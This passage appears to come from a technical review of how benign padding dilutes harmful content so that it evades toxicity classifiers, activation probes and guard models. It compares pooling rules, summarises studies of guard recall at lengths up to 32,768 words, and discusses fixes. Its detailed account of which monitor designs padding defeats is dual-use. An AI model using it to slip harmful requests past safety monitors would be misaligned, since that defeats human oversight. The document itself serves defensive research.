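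Despite these errors, the models flagged roughly the right proportion of sentences, and they did this better with lists than with single sentences. If ten sentences are harmful and a model lists ten but gets only six right, its estimate of the proportion is exact, while its recall and precision are both 60%. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a model given a long list has a good idea of how many sentences to flag but lacks enough information, or precise enough attention, to pick the right ones.

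Some of the lost recall may therefore come from flagging fewer sentences rather than from a reduced ability to distinguish harmful sentences from benign ones. Suppose a model's scores for harmful and benign sentences follow two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart, and it always flags as many sentences as are harmful. It would catch 84% of the harmful sentences when they make up half the list, but only about 52% when they make up 5%, even though it separates the two kinds equally well. A lower threshold would recover many of those misses but cause more false alarms. It would help less if the model had failed to register the sentences at all.

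In 1,500-token lists with 25% harmful content, the models generally detected harmful sentences most reliably near the beginning and least reliably near the end, though Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two datasets. The models also detected explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse.

A safeguard only has to find one harmful sentence to block a text, so these results are more encouraging than they look. A model that had an independent 50% chance of spotting each of ten harmful sentences would miss all ten about once in a thousand texts. But a padded request may contain only one harmful passage, which may make up much less than 5% of the text, the lowest share tested here. The models tested are small by current standards, and larger ones may do better.

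### Long texts that quote or condemn abuse

The added text in these experiments is unrelated to the harmful text, but in real documents the surrounding text can change what a moderator should do about an abusive sentence. Words that would justify removing a comment on their own can be acceptable when a historian reprints a racist speech to explain how it was received, or when someone who has been threatened posts the threat to ask for help.

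Gröndahl and colleagues argue that adding hateful material to ordinary speech makes it hateful, while adding benign material to hate speech should never make it ordinary. The second claim holds when the added material is a string of unrelated words, but not when it is a sentence such as "he shouted this at my daughter, and nobody stopped him". Gröndahl and colleagues recommend considering methods, such as keyword lists, that detect only signs of hate. Such methods would resist padding, but they would flag the historian's article however much explanation surrounded the speech.

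In their own tests, adding a swear word to "Food is amazing" raised its Perspective score from 0.02 to 0.68, which shows the problem with reacting to single words. Hosseini and colleagues found a similar problem with negation. When they changed phrases such as "they are stupid" to "they are not stupid", Perspective's scores fell by only 6 to 15 percentage points, and all stayed at 65% or above. A classifier whose scores change so little when "not" is added is unlikely to recognize that a whole paragraph is condemning something.

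Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested Perspective on passages where context matters more. They had people rate the incivility of 219 passages of about 200 words from three American news programmes. These ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with Perspective's scores. Perspective missed sarcasm, giving a score of only 0.12 to one passage that people rated 7.5 on a scale from 1 (civil) to 10 (uncivil). It also gave raised scores to words common in neutral reporting, including the names of social groups, but only one civil passage scored above the usual threshold of 0.5. The researchers did not select passages for quotation, so this is indirect evidence, but it suggests that a classifier trained on comments can be poor at using context even in passages short enough for it to process.

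A classifier therefore can't solve dilution simply by ignoring context. A good classifier would take the surrounding text into account when it bears on the abusive passage and disregard it when it is merely nearby. Attackers could exploit such a classifier by adding insincere condemnation. This is less of a problem for dangerous instructions than for insults, because working instructions for making a weapon are just as useful to a reader when surrounded by condemnation.

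Keeping the text being judged separate from its context is a partial solution. Google's definition of the Perspective service has an optional field for the article or earlier comment that a new comment responds to, so a model could in principle use this material without treating it as part of the comment. This works when a website already knows where each comment begins and ends. But in a single long document, the classifier has to distinguish quotations from the author's own sentences.

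## How pooling rules combine token scores

A toxicity classifier's method of combining words is encoded in its learned weights, so researchers can only infer it from how the score changes when they change the text. Activation probes are easier to study because their developers choose the pooling rule and write it as a formula. In the formulas below, N is the number of tokens, sⱼ is the score of the jth token, and S is the score for the whole text.

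To compare the rules, suppose a probe scores each of the 100 tokens in a harmful passage at +6 and every benign token at −2, and flags a text if S is above 0.

### Averaging every token

Mean pooling has the simplest formula:

S = (Σ sⱼ) / N

The harmful passage alone scores +6. Adding 300 benign tokens brings the total to 600 − 600 = 0, so the mean is also 0 and the probe no longer flags the text. If the same passage is padded to 10,000 tokens, the mean falls to −1.92. In general, S = 8h − 2, where h is the harmful share of the tokens, so the probe misses a harmful passage of any length if it makes up 25% of the text or less.

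Lowering the threshold would not help this probe much. To catch the 10,000-token text, the operator would need a threshold below −1.92, but a wholly benign text scores −2. Real benign texts differ in subject and style, and if their average scores varied by even 0.1, the probe would flag many of them.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, reported this weakness in probes that Anthropic had trained to detect requests for bioweapons information. Mean probes did worse on long inputs, where the dangerous content could be such a small fraction of the text that its signal was "drowned by noise". Their remedy was to compute an exponential moving average of the token scores and take its highest value:

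Eⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·Eⱼ₋₁, starting from E₀ = 0

S = maxⱼ Eⱼ

They set α to 0.5, which had worked best in preliminary experiments. The current token then has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on, so the last ten tokens together have 99.9%. In the invented case, the moving average jumps from −2 to +2 at the first harmful token, reaches +4 at the second and is close to +6 by the tenth. The maximum preserves that value however much benign text follows. (The Anthropic probe first converted each token score to a number between 0 and 1, but the principle is the same.)

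The researchers trained the moving-average probe the same way as the mean probe and changed only the pooling rule after training. They tested both on about 6,500 harmful prompts, including attacks by human testers, and compared them with language models fine-tuned as classifiers. The mean probe did worse than the smallest of these models, which needed about 0.6% of the computation of the largest. The moving-average probe's performance fell between those of models that needed 2% and 9%. The improvement must therefore come from the pooling rule, but the comparison covers prompts of all lengths, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from long ones.

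### Learning which tokens should count

Attention pooling is a weighted average in which the probe learns how much each token should count. It has two learned vectors. One of them, q, determines a token's weight, and the other, v, determines its score. If xⱼ stands for the activations at token j, the rule is:

S = Σ aⱼ·sⱼ, where sⱼ = v·xⱼ and aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·xₖ)

The weights aⱼ add up to 1. Because of the exponential, a token can outweigh thousands of others if its logit, q·x, is high enough. Softmax pooling is a simpler variant in which each token's own score determines its weight, so the probe needs only one learned vector.

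Suppose a text has m harmful tokens and n benign ones, and that each harmful token's logit is higher than each benign token's by d. The harmful tokens then hold this share of the total weight:

m·exp(d) / (m·exp(d) + n)

If d is 0, the harmful tokens' share of the weight equals their share of the tokens, and attention pooling is the same as mean pooling. If d is 5, 100 harmful tokens hold 94% of the weight among 900 benign ones, but only 1.6% among 900,000, where the text in the invented case scores −1.87. The harmful tokens would hold half the weight in that text if exp(d) were 9,000, or d about 9.1. They need only a quarter of the weight to keep the score above the threshold, which still requires a d of about 8.0.

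Each tenfold increase in padding raises the required advantage by 2.3. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the same relationship for attention inside language models, where one relevant token among N needs an advantage that grows with the logarithm of N. Attention pooling is therefore much harder to dilute than mean pooling, but training on short texts does little to push a probe toward an advantage of 9. In a training text with 100 harmful tokens and 900 benign ones, an advantage of 2.2 is enough to give the harmful tokens half the weight.

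In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result. If the gap between the highest and lowest logits can't exceed a fixed amount δ, no token's weight in a text of N tokens can exceed exp(δ)/N, so every weight shrinks towards zero as the text grows. They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. The head put nearly all its weight on the right item in sets of that size, but the weight spread out over the other items in larger sets.

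On about 4,000 tokens of code, the gap averaged 5.7 across the attention heads of Google's open model Gemma 2B and 5.8 across those of Gemma 7B, well short of 9.1. Some heads had much larger gaps, up to 14.8 in Gemma 2B and 32.7 in Gemma 7B. These heads are parts of language models rather than probes, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a probe might learn.

An attention probe can also put its weight on the wrong tokens. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. In one example, "jammer" got the highest score, but "research" and "purposes" got most of the weight, so the probe classified the text as low-stakes. They also found that adding low-stakes text to a high-stakes request could lower the probe's score, even when the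 addition was only a few words.

### Keeping only the highest scores

Max pooling takes the single highest token score, S = maxⱼ sⱼ. Kramár and colleagues extended it for their Gemini probes in a design they call MultiMax. A small neural network first transforms the activations at each token into a vector yⱼ. Several heads then score every token, each with its own learned vector vₕ, and the probe adds up the highest score from each head:

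S = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Different heads can respond to different signs of harm, which may occur at different places in the text. Other researchers have begun to use MultiMax as a baseline. *Speculative Probing* (2026), for example, describes it as designed to prevent dilution in long contexts.

Under max pooling, benign padding can lower a text's score only by changing the scores of the harmful tokens. Only padding that comes before those tokens can do this, because a language model computes the activations at each token from the text before it. The drawback of max pooling is that one benign token with an unusually high score is enough to flag a text, and a longer text is more likely to contain one.

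McKenzie and colleagues introduced a compromise, the maximum of rolling means. The probe averages the scores in every window of w consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

S = maxₜ (sₜ₋w₊₁ + … + sₜ) / w

With windows of ten tokens, the harmful passage in the invented case still scores +6, but a single stray token at +6 in a benign text raises the highest average only to −1.2. At least three of the ten tokens must score +6 for the text to be flagged. McKenzie and colleagues used windows of 40 tokens, in which at least 11 would have to score +6.

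Kramár and colleagues combined this rule with attention. Their probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens:

S = maxₜ (Σ aⱼ·sⱼ / Σ aⱼ), with both sums over the window that ends at token t

Every aⱼ has the same denominator, which depends on the whole text, but it appears in both sums and cancels out, so tokens outside a window don't affect that window's average. The most important token in a window has to outweigh nine others, rather than 900,000.

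He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that both softmax and max pooling let a few high-scoring tokens decide the outcome, which causes false alarms when harmless scientific text contains alarming terms. They instead trained a probe to average the scores of the 8 highest-scoring windows, each 16 tokens long. On tests about chemical weapons with Llama 3.1 8B, their probe scored 81.0 out of 100 on a measure that emphasises performance at low false alarm rates. A probe modelled on Anthropic's, which gives the most confident windows most of the weight in training, scored 78.9, and the rolling attention design scored 70.1.

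The K highest windows can overlap, so eight of them may cover as few as 23 tokens. The rule therefore requires a somewhat longer run of evidence than a single window does, but the evidence can all come from one part of the text. A 100-token passage easily supplies eight windows, whatever surrounds it. He et al. warn that an attacker could dilute their probe's signal with benign scaffolding, but they did not test this. Such an attack would probably have to break up the harmful passage or change its token scores, since adding text around the passage does not change the highest windows.

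The table below applies the rules to the invented case. The last column is for a benign text of 10,000 tokens in which one stray token scores +6. For attention pooling, d is 5.

| Pooling rule | Harmful passage alone | With 9,900 benign tokens | With 900,000 benign tokens | One stray token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +6.0 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention | +6.0 | +2.8 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Moving average, then maximum | +6.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 | +2.0 |
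| Maximum | +6.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means, 10 tokens | +6.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 | −1.2 |
| Average of the 8 highest windows, 16 tokens | +6.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 | −1.5 |

The moving average flags the text with one stray token because the newest token always has half the weight. Rolling means handle this text better, but real benign texts such as security manuals also contain runs of several suspicious tokens.

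Some newer probes pool more than once. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, summarise the tokens within each layer of the model, then combine the layers. Dilution would mainly be a risk at the first step, because adding text increases the number of tokens but not the number of layers.

### Training a probe with one label per text

Like toxicity classifiers, probes usually learn from one label per text, which causes a problem if the probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. A probe trained to predict the final label at every token would learn to give the opening a 50% chance of being harmful.

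Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham et al.) changes how much each position counts in training. It averages the token scores over the last 16 tokens and weights the training error at each position by the exponential of that average. Positions that already look harmful therefore dominate the training, and the benign stretches of a harmful conversation have little effect. Probes trained with both the averaging and the weighting let through the fewest attacks, and those trained with neither let through the most. In use, the probe keeps a moving average as the model writes and flags the conversation as soon as the average passes the threshold, which amounts to taking the maximum of the average over all positions.

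Checking the running score at every token would give even a mean probe some protection. If the harmful passage comes first, the mean is +6 after 100 tokens, and the probe can flag the text before processing any padding. Padding placed before the passage would still work. Attention pooling also allows such checks, since Kramár and colleagues show that a probe can update the weighted average with each new token by storing only two numbers per head.

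### Why averages do well on short texts

Averages often work better than maximums on short texts, despite the weakness these calculations show. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules on activations from Llama 3.3 70B, using medical notes, chatbot conversations and other texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best. Max pooling and the maximum of rolling means were generally worse, although they nearly matched them on one set of medical dialogues. A probe that used only the last token consistently did poorly.

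The researchers' explanation is that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on context from all its tokens, and only the three averaging rules use every token. On the medical dialogues, a few specific words may have been enough. Similarly, Kramár and colleagues found that ordinary attention pooling did slightly better than MultiMax or rolling means on public datasets for tasks such as judging ethical statements and classifying news, where the training and test texts were alike. A developer who tested only on short texts could therefore reasonably choose a rule that fails on long ones.

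### Tests on prompts of nearly a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of pooling rules under heavy padding. They trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them single short prompts. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points, then used validation data with no long prompts to select the best probe and set its threshold.

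To make the long test prompts, the researchers had Gemini name public code repositories related to a request, then added their code until the prompt was close to the maximum length. The benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers built the attack prompts similarly, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Because the code was on a related subject, it probably interfered with a probe's scoring more than random text would have.

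A weighted error summarises each classifier's performance on nine tests, only two of which use long prompts. It weights misses, false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions and false alarms on ordinary traffic in the ratio 5:2:50. The published totals match a calculation that averages the rates within each of these three groups and then combines the averages in that ratio.

| Classifier | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long benign prompts | Missed short attacks | Weighted error |
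|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, moving average then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 8.63% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 38.14% |
| Trained with attention, scored with MultiMax | 0.0% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 21.93% |
| Rolling attention (the selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 2.64% |
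| Trained with rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 1.73% | 1.85% | 8.12% | 2.50% |
| The same with 20 heads | 0.0% | 6.53% | 8.35% | 4.50% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 4.76% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long text | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.42% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.41% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 3.71% |

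The mean and attention probes behaved much as the formulas predict. Both caught most short attacks, missed nearly all the long ones, and almost never flagged a long benign prompt. The attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks and raised no false alarms on long benign prompts. Kramár and colleagues, who report these results, nevertheless write that attention pooling suffers from "overtriggering on long contexts", which would mean too many false alarms. In the same passage they say that MultiMax prevents dilution of the signal, which fits the results much better.

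MultiMax missed at most one long attack in each of its pure forms, but it flagged 7.76% of long benign prompts with the standard number of heads and 82.14% with 20 heads, which makes the 20-head version unusable. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because results for several MultiMax variants depended heavily on the random starting point. Switching from attention to MultiMax after training gave a false alarm rate of 43.97%. Attention training does little to stop a benign token from getting a high score as long as its weight is low, and MultiMax ignores the weights.

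Training with rolling attention avoided most of this problem. The selected probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long benign prompts. The same kind of probe missed 1.73% and flagged 1.85% when scored with MultiMax. The moving-average probe also missed 1.73% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of long benign prompts, about seven times as many. Both designs resist dilution, so the difference comes from how well they distinguish harmful tokens from benign ones. The rolling attention probe does this with a small neural network and several heads, while the moving-average probe uses one set of linear weights.

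Differences of a percentage point or two between miss rates mean little. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, in which case 3.03% is seven missed attacks and 1.73% is four. A miss rate of zero in a set this small is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. The miss rates also combine all three positions of the harmful request, so they do not show whether code placed before the request caused more misses than code placed after it.

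The weighted error can be low even when a probe fails completely on padded prompts. Missing every long attack adds about 1.8 percentage points to the weighted error, the same as flagging 4% of long benign prompts. This is why the mean probe has a lower weighted error than the moving-average probe, even though the mean probe missed 229 of the 231 long attacks and the moving-average probe missed four. The weighting may be sensible for a company whose traffic is nearly all benign, but a developer who looked only at the weighted error would not learn that padding defeats the mean probe.

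An earlier version of the study gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, which led to higher thresholds. With those thresholds, the mean probe missed all the long attacks and the attention probe missed 92.21%. The selected probe missed 9.96%, more than three times its miss rate with the weight of 5, while its false alarms on long benign prompts fell from 1.23% to 0.37%. The miss rate therefore depends on the operator's choice of threshold as well as the pooling rule. The moving-average probe and the rolling attention probe with MultiMax scoring again had identical miss rates, at 4.76%, but their false alarm rates were 4.19% and 0.49%, respectively.

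Kramár and colleagues also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Both designs the researchers kept use pooling similar to MultiMax. The final one uses learned weights to combine each feature's highest and lowest values, so added text could in principle lower its score. Because the search used some long prompts to compare designs, its result on long attacks is less impressive than that of the rolling attention probes.

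### Long training texts and prompted classifiers

Changing the training data can also fix an attention probe, without a new pooling rule. When Kramár and colleagues trained one on long prompts as well as short ones, its miss rate on long attacks fell from 87.88% to 1.34%, with 1.17% false alarms. Attention pooling can therefore work at a million tokens if the training data lead the probe to learn a large enough logit advantage. Veličković and colleagues' proof still implies that enough additional text would dilute the probe's attention if its logits have a fixed limit, but an attacker could not add that much because Gemini accepts only about a million tokens.

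The drawback of training on long prompts is the cost. The activations did not fit into the memory of the researchers' processors, so they had to build a system to load them in pieces, and training cost 22 times as much. The rolling attention probes did about as well after training only on short text, so changing the pooling rule is much cheaper for a developer who retrains often or wants to compare many designs.

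The three prompted classifiers in the table are ordinary Gemini models that received the whole text with an instruction to judge whether it was a cyberattack request. They have no explicit pooling rule. Flash Lite, the smallest, missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. Flash and Pro missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones. The two test sets contained different harmful requests, so this does not mean that padding helped, but any loss from dilution must have been small. Flash Lite's result shows that a classifier can miss harmful passages in long text even without an explicit averaging step.

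## Why guard models miss harmful passages in long text

Guard models, like the prompted Gemini classifiers, have no step that explicitly averages the evidence, but padding still lowers their recall, often by a large amount.

### From a whole text to one word

The operator's software inserts the text into a template that contains instructions and ends where the guard model's answer should begin. The model processes the filled template from left to right. At the last token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and the token with the highest logit becomes the answer. The guard therefore labels the text unsafe if "unsafe" has a higher logit than "safe". The logit margin is the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit. A margin of +2 makes "unsafe" about seven times as likely as "safe", and a margin of −1 makes "safe" nearly three times as likely as "unsafe".

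Information about a harmful passage can reach the last token only through attention. In each layer, many attention heads take weighted averages of information from the tokens so far, with weights set by the same softmax rule as in attention pooling. Each head's weights add up to 1, so any weight on the padding leaves less for the harmful passage. A guard has hundreds of heads across many layers, and information can also travel indirectly through the tokens that follow the passage. This gives the guard more ways to preserve the evidence than a probe with one set of weights, but its design does not guarantee that one harmful passage will outweigh thousands of benign words.

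Some guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *Shieldstral* (2026), a paper on a small guard of the same name, contrasts the guard's single-token verdict with the long reasoning traces of GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Nemotron 3.5. Reasoning could help with long texts by restating the harmful passage close to the final token, but only if the model first finds the passage.

### Thirteen guard models at eight lengths

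Chen and colleagues took their short passages from 17 safety benchmarks and placed each one in the Wikipedia text at the start, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end. This gave 17,600 harmful and 12,800 benign texts at eight lengths. Two of the 13 guards have a middle category, "controversial", so the researchers ran them in both a strict setting that counts it as unsafe and a loose setting that counts it as safe, for a total of 15 configurations. The table shows unsafe recall and, for the longest texts, the share of all answers that the researchers' software could not parse.

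| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Unparseable at 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 83.73% | 81.27% | 68.91% | 6.50% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.86% | 86.95% | 50.32% | 0.00% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88.36% | 63.32% | 44.50% | 0.29% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 87.86% | 79.95% | 33.45% | 0.00% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 83.00% | 70.09% | 32.41% | 0.18% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 64.41% | 17.09% | 25.09% | 7.45% |
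| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, strict | 84.59% | 68.68% | 18.36% | 0.00% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 8B | 78.05% | 36.91% | 16.86% | 36.03% |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | 77.23% | 23.55% | 14.55% | 0.03% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.14% | 25.86% | 14.50% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, loose | 56.50% | 39.27% | 10.32% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, loose | 51.45% | 34.41% | 8.09% | 0.00% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.50% | 9.09% | 7.27% | 0.29% |
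| WildGuard 7B | 86.36% | 13.73% | 0.09% | 39.71% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.45% | 6.73% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Average recall fell from 73% to 23% across all 15 configurations, or from 76% to 25% without the loose settings. Much of the loss came early. Without the loose settings, the average was already 64% at 1,024 words and 45% at 4,096. Recall on benign texts (the fraction correctly labelled safe) changed by only about one percentage point on average, so the guards shifted towards labelling texts "safe" rather than simply becoming erratic.

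WildGuard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard had similar recall on short texts, but on long ones WildGuard's fell to 0.1% and GPT-OSS-Safeguard's only to 69%. Neither model size nor reasoning fully explains the differences between models. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is the largest of the 13 models and reasons before answering, but Llama Guard 4 is the second largest and did very badly, and Nemotron Reasoning lost 63 points even though it also reasons. PolyGuard's recall was high partly because it flags texts readily, including about a third of the benign texts at 256 words.

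Some of the recorded misses were unparseable answers, which Chen and colleagues counted as wrong whichever label was correct. At 32,768 words, each guard judged 2,200 harmful and 1,600 benign texts, and WildGuard gave about 1,509 unparseable answers. It got only 689 benign texts wrong, so at least 820 harmful texts (37%) must have received unparseable answers. Treating unparseable answers as flags would have caught those texts but also blocked many benign ones. WildGuard still labelled between 31% and 63% of the harmful texts safe. GPT-OSS-Safeguard gave 247 unparseable answers. If all of them were for harmful texts, they would account for 11 of the 15 points of recall it lost, so it may have resisted dilution even better than its recall suggests.

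ShieldGemma gave readable answers and labelled every text of at least 16,384 words as safe. It is built on Gemma 2, which accepts only 8,192 tokens, so truncation or a similar limit may explain its zero recall at those lengths. But its recall was already below 7% at 4,096 words, which fits within that limit.

The guards also detected passages in prompts more reliably at the two ends than in the middle, and this advantage grew from 7 percentage points at 256 words to 31 at 16,384. In responses, they did best when the passage came at the start. Chen and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because the template leads guards to look for instructions at both ends of a user's message but mainly check the opening of an answer. At 32,768 words, recall for passages at the end of a prompt dropped from 55% to 31%, so the guards missed most of them even in a favourable position.

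*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect in retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. The researchers attached five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. The verdicts of five guard models changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of the changes were from correct to incorrect. Adding just one passage caused most of the changes, and increasing the number to ten had little further effect on three of the models.

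One of those three was Llama Guard 3, which lost 40 points by 4,096 words in Chen and colleagues' test. A likely reason for the disagreement is that She and colleagues used a standard template that separates the request from the documents, while Chen and colleagues placed the harmful passage directly in other prose. If so, a guard may handle benign text much better when the prompt marks which part is the request. Length probably does not explain the disagreement, since prompts with eight passages usually exceeded Llama Guard 2's 8,000-token limit.

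The two studies also had conflicting results on whether related text does more damage than random text. The guards Chen and colleagues tested had recall 2 to 4 points higher when the padding was on the same subject as the passage. In She and colleagues' tests of guards checking answers, related documents changed more verdicts than random ones did for four of five models. Both effects are small, and She and colleagues' figures include verdicts that changed from wrong to right.

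### How cleanly repetition isolates length

Chen and colleagues attributed most of the loss in their test to dilution because recall fell only from 85% to 68% when copies of the harmful passage filled the whole text. But repeating the passage does not isolate the effect of length. A 100-word passage occurs more than 300 times in a text of 32,768 words, which gives the guard many more chances to detect it and could hide some of the loss caused by length. Repetition could also confuse some guards in ways that ordinary long text would not, which would exaggerate the effect of length. Chen and colleagues repeated only harmful passages, so their results do not show whether the guards would also flag harmless text more often when it was repeated.

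*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports another test, in which two general-purpose language models were given one copy of the relevant passage and could not attend to the added text. The researchers masked the added tokens but still counted their positions, so the passage stayed as far from the question as before. With 30,000 masked tokens, performance dropped by at least 7.9% for both models.

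Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found a problem with this method. Liu hid one statement, such as a river's secret code, in a long text and asked small language models for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B was still 96% to 99% accurate. When Liu masked the same text, accuracy fell to around 50%. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which models never encounter in training, so the gap itself seems to lower accuracy. Visible text lowered accuracy severely only when it competed with the answer. When Liu filled the space with similar statements, some giving the same river a different code, accuracy was 11% to 21%.

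Adding neutral text had almost no effect on performance in Liu's test, but it made guards much worse at detecting harmful passages. This may be because Liu's question named exactly what the model had to find. A guard has to look for anything that breaks a long list of rules, so no particular word in its instructions points to the harmful passage. Most developers also train guards on short texts, where there is little need to pick out a passage.

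Length can lower accuracy even without dilution. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) tested a part of kNNGuard that compares the activations at a prompt's last token with those of 100 labelled example prompts and scores the prompt by the most similar ones. Ronchetti measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random benign one (0.5 is guessing). With short examples, AUROC was 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens but 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000. The harmful subject ran throughout the long prompts, so dilution probably does not explain the drop. Replacing the short examples with longer ones raised AUROC on the long prompts to 0.722.

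Most of the loss therefore occurred because the last token's activations shifted as prompts grew longer and matched those from the short examples poorly. A guard model trained only on short text could have the same problem, because its verdict also depends on the last token. The 18 points that Chen and colleagues' guards lost under repetition are best treated as a rough estimate of such effects.

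### Attention, margin and verdict

To find out how padding changes the verdict, Chen and colleagues examined six guards in more detail: Llama Guard 3, Nemotron Guard V2 and V3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard-Gen and YuFeng-XGuard. They measured how much of the last token's attention went to the harmful passage, averaged over all heads and layers. As the length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, this share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while attention to the padding rose.

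A harmful passage of fixed length makes up a 128 times smaller share of a 32,768-word text than of a 256-word one. The guards' average recall fell much less, from 79% to 29%, so they singled out the passage far better than a plain average over the text would.

The logit margin fell along with attention. On short texts, most harmful passages had a positive margin. At 32,768 words, the margins of all six guards had shifted towards "safe", and several guards had many margins below zero, which changes the verdict to "safe". With repeated passages, attention to the harmful text rose with length, and most guards' margins stayed about the same or increased slightly. Much of the 18-point average loss under repetition may therefore have come from the other seven models, some of which gave unparseable answers or had short context limits.

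These measurements fit a causal chain in which padding draws attention away from the passage, which shrinks the margin and changes the verdict. But attention, margin and recall all change with length, so they could be correlated without one causing another. To control for length, Chen and colleagues computed partial correlations across 48 data points, one for each combination of guard and length. These were 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall.

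Margin and recall are correlated almost by definition, because recall is essentially the fraction of harmful texts with a margin above zero. The correlation between attention and margin is more informative, but the 48 points come from only six models, and guards that attend more to harmful passages may also be better in other ways. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strict evidence of causation.

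Liu found a similar relationship in individual trials. Across five models and more than 126,000 trials, the attention left on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the added text reduced performance, while length explained 2% to 8%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance barely changed until attention had fallen to about half its level in a short text, and then it dropped quickly. A similar threshold in guard models would help explain how a threefold to fivefold fall in attention can reduce recall so much. But Liu's evidence is also correlational, and attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation when no statement contradicted the correct one.

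### What the interventions establish

Chen and colleagues also found much stronger evidence of causation by changing what the six guards could attend to. On harmful texts of 8,192 to 32,768 words, the guards had an average recall of 47.8%. Recall rose to 70.2% when everything except the harmful passage and the template was hidden, but fell to 24.0% when an equal amount of random padding was left visible instead. The improvement therefore came from removing the padding while keeping the passage, not just from shortening the visible text.

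The guards still flagged 24% of the texts when the harmful passage was hidden, so some of their correct verdicts do not depend on that passage. The 47.8% baseline is also higher than the same guards' recall in the main results would suggest for texts of these lengths. The direction of the changes is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

The second intervention directly increased the guards' attention to harmful passages. Just 5% of attention heads account for 28% to 52% of this attention. Mostly the same heads attend to harmful passages in the models the guards were built from, and guard training seems to have strengthened them rather than created new ones. The researchers selected the 5% of heads that most consistently attended more to the harmful passage than to the padding, multiplied their attention to the passage by 2, 4 or 8, and rescaled the weights to add up to 1. Recall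 rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change to randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

Attention in the selected heads therefore affects the verdict, but seems to be a small part of the problem. Multiplying it by 8 should more than compensate for a threefold to fivefold fall, yet this recovered only 6.4 points, while hiding the padding recovered 22. The rest of the damage may come from other heads, or it may arise before the last token, if padding disrupts the information that earlier tokens collect and pass on. The interventions are strong evidence that padding causes misses, but weaker evidence that it does so mainly by reducing the last token's attention.

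### Sharpening selected attention heads

An operator can't amplify attention to a harmful passage without knowing where it is. Chen and colleagues' practical version, attention-head sharpening, doesn't require the location. It divides the selected heads' attention logits by a temperature, τ, between 0 and 1 before the softmax, which widens the existing gaps between tokens' logits. If a harmful token's logit is 5 higher than those of the benign tokens, a τ of 0.5 makes the difference 10. In the earlier example of 100 harmful tokens among 900,000 benign ones, this would raise the harmful tokens' share of the attention weight from 1.6% to 71%.

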